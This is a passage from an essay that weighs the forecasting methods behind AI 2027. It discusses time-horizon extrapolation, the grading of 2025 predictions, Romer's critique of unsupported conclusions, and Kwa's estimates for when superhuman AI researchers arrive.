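A pace of 0.75 gives mid-2027, and 0.6 gives early 2028. This method assumes that later events will slip in the same proportion as earlier ones, and it needs neither a required time horizon nor a value for research taste. According to the February post, growth in compute and staff would probably slow, and adjusting for this moved the forecast for full coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028.

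The grades test the predicted growth of revenue, compute and time horizons. They hardly test uplift, which scored badly mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, came out after *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project now estimates that uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, and says the grade is arguably too harsh.

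Accurate benchmark predictions also cannot show what the benchmarks mean for automation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people may expect AGI to arrive late because they expect slow benchmark progress, or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI. The 2025 results are evidence about only the first reason. They also contain almost no information about research taste far above the human level, since AI had not reached that level.

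A sharper test was due at the end of 2026. At the pace of the *AI 2027* story, the old timelines model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a hand-built run of the new model implies about a year. Both are far longer than the 16 hours that METR's original suite can measure reliably. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might give up measuring time horizons by 2027, which could leave forecasters unable to tell whether the horizons were growing steadily or heading for infinity.

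### How far Romer's charge holds

Romer's complaint about conclusions that a model does not support applies to parts of the April 2025 release, especially the graph that no simulation had produced. People who promoted *AI 2027* also sometimes cited the length of its supporting research as a reason to take it seriously, although much of it had been used only to inform guesses about the dates. Lifland wrote that he hesitated to add a prominent warning about the guessed parameters because readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless. He conceded that this might be motivated reasoning, and the project later added a disclaimer.

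The charge is much weaker against the December 2025 model. Its makers publish the code, say which values are intuitive guesses and invite readers to change them. Kwa and titotal could find faults in these models largely because the forecasters had published so much. A clearly labelled guess is not mathiness in Romer's sense, but labelling it does not supply Romer's second link, the one to observation. Readers can learn that Lifland chose the required time horizon by judgement, but they still have nothing to check it against.

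Conclusions from a simple model can be overstated too. Kwa concluded, from his model and from variations on the AI Futures Model, that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he also reports that his median date for 99% automation moves into 2036 if 1/v is greater than 3.6, and his range for 1/v extends to 4.2.
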